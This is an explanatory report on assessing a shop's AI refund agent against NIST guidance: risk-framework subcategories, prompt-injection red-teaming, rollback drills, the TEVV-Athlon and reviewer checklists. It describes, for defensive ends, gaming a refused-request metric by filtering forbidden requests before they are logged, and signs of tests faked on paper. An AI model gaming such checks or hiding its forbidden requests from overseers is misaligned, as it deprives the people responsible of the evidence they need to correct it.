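Rollback fits best under Manage 2.4, which calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. According to myctrl.tools, a website that explains such controls, superseding means bypassing and may be necessary for one component or the whole system. At the shop, switching off the refund tool disengages a component, and restoring the old release configuration supersedes the faulty one. Manage 2.3 covers responding to and recovering from a previously unknown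 risk. Staff practise this when a colleague secretly plants a fault. Manage 4.1 includes recovery and change management in monitoring after release.

The case for undo is weaker because "recover" could mean only getting the service running again, or it could also include correcting 60 overpayments. Manage 4.3 adds that organisations should tell affected people about incidents and document the recovery. Even so, a shop with a good off switch could meet a narrow reading of "recover" without ever correcting the refunds.

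Under Measure 2.5, the organisation should show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. One accurate run can't show reliability, and researchers at Princeton University called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" in their comment on AI 800-2. To document those limits, the team has to state, for example, that its test emails included no gift cards. Under Measure 2.13, the team should evaluate its own metrics and processes, and it does this by comparing the automatic grader with staff and running stored attacks on an unprotected agent. Under the Core, the organisation chooses its own pass marks and has to set its own risk tolerance (Map 1.5).

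### Other subcategories that apply to the shop

The shop's records also address several less obvious subcategories, some of which cover problems that a team focused on the main tests could easily miss.

| Subcategory | What it asks for | The shop's record |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.7 | Safe decommissioning | Proof that the retired agent's password no longer works |
| Measure 1.1 | Documentation of risks that the team will not or cannot measure | A note that 6,000 emails can't show a failure rate of one in 52,000 |
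| Measure 1.3 | Assessment by people who did not develop the system | The tester's name and role |
| Measure 2.10 | Examination of privacy risk | Results of the tests with two invented customers |
| Measure 3.3 | A way for users to report problems and appeal | Log of customers who challenged a refusal, and the outcomes |
| Manage 1.1 | A decision on whether to go ahead | Signed release note |
| Manage 3.2 | Monitoring of pre-trained models | Dates on which the supplier changed the model, with the reruns that followed |

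Measure 3.3 is a useful check on all the tests. If staff overturn 30 of 40 challenged refusals in a month, the agent may have a fault that the test emails missed. This doesn't show that 75% of all refusals are wrong, because customers with good claims are more likely to complain. Someone should still read the 30 cases and add them to the tuning data.

### NIST documents with more specific advice

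NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks and suggests actions under the Core's subcategories. The risks most relevant to the refund agent are information security, data privacy, confabulation (confident false statements) and human overreliance (discussed under human-AI configuration).

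*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) points out that the profile names prompt injection. Under Measure 2.7, NIST suggests red-teaming against it, which supports the main table's reading of that subcategory. Under Manage 2.4, NIST suggests setting criteria for deactivating a system, but those criteria don't cover how to reverse a payment. NIST also limited the profile to risks that had evidence in 2024, and most of the evidence on agents that take actions is newer.

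NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218) describes good practice for writing and maintaining software. Its companion for generative AI, SP 800-218A, comes closer than the Core to mentioning the rollback test, because it recommends criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. The shop's drill puts such criteria into practice by naming who decides and timing the decision. NIST is revising the main framework and lists version 1.2 as an initial public draft, with new practices for secure and reliable development and delivery.

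Boundary tests have a more direct basis in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which covers access enforcement and least privilege. Its recovery controls also apply to rollback. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular kind of system, and in August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Such an overlay could help with the confused-deputy problem between the refund agent and the accounts agent.

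NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025), the draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Securing AI systems is the most relevant of these to the shop. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni criticised the draft for lacking guidance on systems in which one AI directs another. That gap wouldn't affect the refund agent alone, but it might affect the shop if it let its agents delegate tasks to each other.

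Some of these documents are drafts, so a report that cites one should give its version and date.

| Document | Most useful for | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Organising all the evidence | Final, January 2023; revision in progress |
| AI 600-1 | Prompt injection, deactivation | Final, July 2024 |
| SP 800-218A | Criteria for returning to an earlier model | Final, July 2024 |
| SP 800-218, version 1.2 | Controlled development and delivery | Initial public draft |
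| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Permissions, recovery | Proposed in August 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Security of the whole system | Preliminary draft, December 2025; comments closed in January 2026 |
| AI 800-2 | Benchmark procedure | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis | Final, February 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing a complete evaluation | Initial public draft, August 2026; comments closed in October |

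### The TEVV-Athlon

AI 200-2 describes the TEVV-Athlon, an assessment that each organisation designs around its own objectives. NIST says that events and tools produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The announcement doesn't define these three terms further. One plausible reading is that an event is an occasion on which the team tests the system, a tool is a means of recording or judging the result, and a block is the subject of the resulting data. On that reading, the refund agent's assessment could look like this:

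| Event | Tools | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Run of the 1,000 sealed emails | Comparison with the expected payments; staff review of 200 conversations | Right decisions |
| Direct calls to the enforcing layer | A separate program that contains the permission table | Compliance with limits |
| Adapted attacks on 47 tasks | A check of the payment records | Resistance to prompt injection |
| Rollback drill | Timestamps; comparison of the system before and after | Recovery |

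The names of the four stages come from Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. He is a consultant on risk and compliance who has read the draft. The shop could work through them as follows:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The owner states what the release decision depends on. The agent has to save more money than its mistakes cost, and the expected loss to attackers must be at most $10,000 a year.
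2. **Define and construct.** The team turns these aims into measures, chooses the events and tools, and signs the pass marks.
3. **Apply and measure.** The tester runs the events on one release configuration and keeps the raw records.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** The head of customer service examines what the results jointly support and what they leave uncertain.

Suppose the agent gets 968 of the 1,000 emails right, above the pass mark of 962. The enforcing layer makes no mistakes, and the drill goes well. But an attack succeeds on one of the 47 tasks, so the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 9.7%. With 20 serious attackers a year and a loss of $8,000 per success, the expected loss could be as high as about $15,500 a year. The agent therefore fails, because its score on ordinary mail can't make up for the attack result.

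Lowering the daily cap to about $5,100 would bring the expected loss within budget, but ordinary refunds already total about $6,000 a day. The lower cap would delay honest customers' refunds, so the team has to strengthen the defences and test them on new tasks.

Marks also reports that the draft warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target. Developers who tune a system to a benchmark may learn little about how it performs in real use. The draft recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including real-world testing.

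The same thing can happen with a safety measure. Suppose the head of customer service sets a target of no refused requests in the enforcing layer's log. A developer could meet it by having the agent's software discard forbidden requests before they reach the layer. The log would show no refusals, but the team would no longer see when a new prompt made the model request more forbidden payments. The team should treat the count of refused requests as a warning sign and judge releases on several measures that are harder to manipulate together.

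Marks would ask what the evaluation proved instead of whether the AI passed. He worries that companies will turn the TEVV-Athlon into another checklist. Some standardisation is still useful, because the shop can't compare two releases if it changes the tests each time. It can keep a fixed set of tests for comparison and add new ones to look for problems the fixed set misses.

### The planned TEVV standard

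NIST released its outline for a TEVV standard on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). The outline is part of a project in which NIST writes early proposals, called zero drafts, to speed up formal standards. Dunietz said in the slide presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST was turning its outlines and the comments on them into concrete text. When NIST last updated the project's web page, on 30 July 2026, the TEVV text was still a draft outline, while a companion proposal on public documentation for models and datasets was already a full draft.

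A finished zero draft would be only a proposal. NIST plans to submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee proposes the project and the international subcommittee accepts it, the text will go through the usual consensus process, where NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor. Nobody can comply with this standard yet, so a supplier that claims to meet "the NIST TEVV standard" should explain which document it means.

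The standard may also include little about attack testing. NIST intends it as a general framework and has put individual methods in an appendix, because many are still changing quickly. TechNet (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked NIST to move adversarial evaluation into the main text and make it a core step for high-risk systems.

TechNet's argument is a good one for agents that handle money, because tests on ordinary requests can miss weaknesses that only an attacker would look for. NIST's caution also makes sense, because a fixed list of attacks would soon be outdated. The standard could require attack testing for high-risk systems and let the tester choose the attacks.

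NIST is revising the AI Risk Management Framework separately from this work. The current Core carries a notice that a new version is in progress, with no publication date. The shop should file its evidence under both the test name and the subcategory number, so that it can update the mapping without reorganising the records.

### When voluntary guidance gains legal force

NIST's AI framework and its profiles are voluntary, but a contract can make their practices binding. If the shop licensed its agent to other retailers and promised to "follow the AI RMF", the two sides could disagree about what that required, because NIST says the Core's actions are not a checklist. A more useful contract would require specific work, such as a prompt-injection test before each release and a report of the release configuration and the number of attempts. The shop should be equally specific when it buys. Its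 contract with the model supplier could require 60 days' notice before the supplier retires a model, which would leave time to test the existing prompt on a replacement.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for federal agencies, has published a draft clause for AI contracts. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the clause would cover security incidents and give the government rights to evaluate systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. The article mentions no requirement to follow NIST's framework. However, GSA is also working with CAISI on evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies could adopt and later write into their contracts. SP 800-53 already has more force than the AI framework because most federal information systems must use its controls. An AI overlay could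 therefore affect government suppliers sooner than a change to the Core would.

Some state laws favour companies that use NIST's guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through testing, including red-teaming. The defence also covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. But the Act's bans mostly concern intentional misuse, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination, so the defence would rarely help in a dispute about a wrong refund.

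Colorado's 2024 AI law included a defence linked to NIST's framework, but the legislature later postponed the law's start. A company that wants to rely on either state's provision should have a lawyer check the current text. It should also keep dated records, because a mapping table written after a complaint is poor evidence of what it did earlier.

### A reviewer's page

A reviewer can begin with four questions from Marks: what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test. In its outline, NIST asks for similar information in the evaluation report, including how the results may change over time. The answers should match the records below.

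| Record to request | What it should show | Sign of a test done only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Release configuration | Exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and settings | The report names only the model |
| Specification | A testable statement beside each rule | Words such as "appropriate" with no way to check them |
| Data records | Date of the split, hashes, duplicates found, every use of the sealed set | The log has one entry, although the team tested four versions |
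| Pass marks | Signature and date from before the first run | The mark is just below the score |
| Boundary results | Each direct call, the layer's response and the payment record | Screenshots of the model politely declining |
| Approval records | How many planted wrong requests each person caught | A procedure, but no test of the people |
| Attack records | Threat model, every attempt, adapted attacks, confirmation that the agent read them | "No vulnerabilities found", with no number of attempts |
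| Test environment | Failed outside connections, rejected credentials, time to stop | A network diagram and nothing else |
| Rollback drill | The planted fault, times for each step, the restored version's score, corrected payments | Times in round numbers and nothing to improve |
| Release decision | Known weaknesses, who accepted them and why | The same person built, tested and approved the agent |

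Bills and timestamps are good evidence because they usually come from systems the test team doesn't control. The 10,000 runs in the pre-release test should cost $400 in model fees, so a bill of $12 for that day would cover only about 300. Discounts or a cheaper model could explain part of the difference, so the reviewer should ask before accusing anyone. Similarly, 47 attack tasks with 25 attempts each should leave 1,175 conversations in the log.

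A perfect score can be a good or bad sign, depending on what the team tested. The enforcing layer should handle all 900 combinations correctly. But if the agent gets all 1,000 sealed emails right, the reviewer should look for leakage or a faulty grader, because an agent that is right 97% of the time would almost never get a perfect score by chance.

The reviewer should also choose a few results at random and trace each one from the report to the conversation and the payment record. If the team chooses the examples, it can pick the only ones for which it kept records. For a test that found a fault, the reviewer should ask what the team changed and see the results of the rerun. A year of reports without a fault may mean that the agent is excellent, but more often it means that the testing wasn't thorough.

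Finally, the reviewer can ask for a short demonstration in the closed copy. The tester requests a refund of $200.01 without approval, directly from the enforcing layer, and shows that no payment went out. Then the reviewer phones the person on duty, without warning, and asks them to switch off the refund tool in the test copy. If that person has to ask who is allowed to do it, the staff can't yet carry out the shop's written shutdown procedure.
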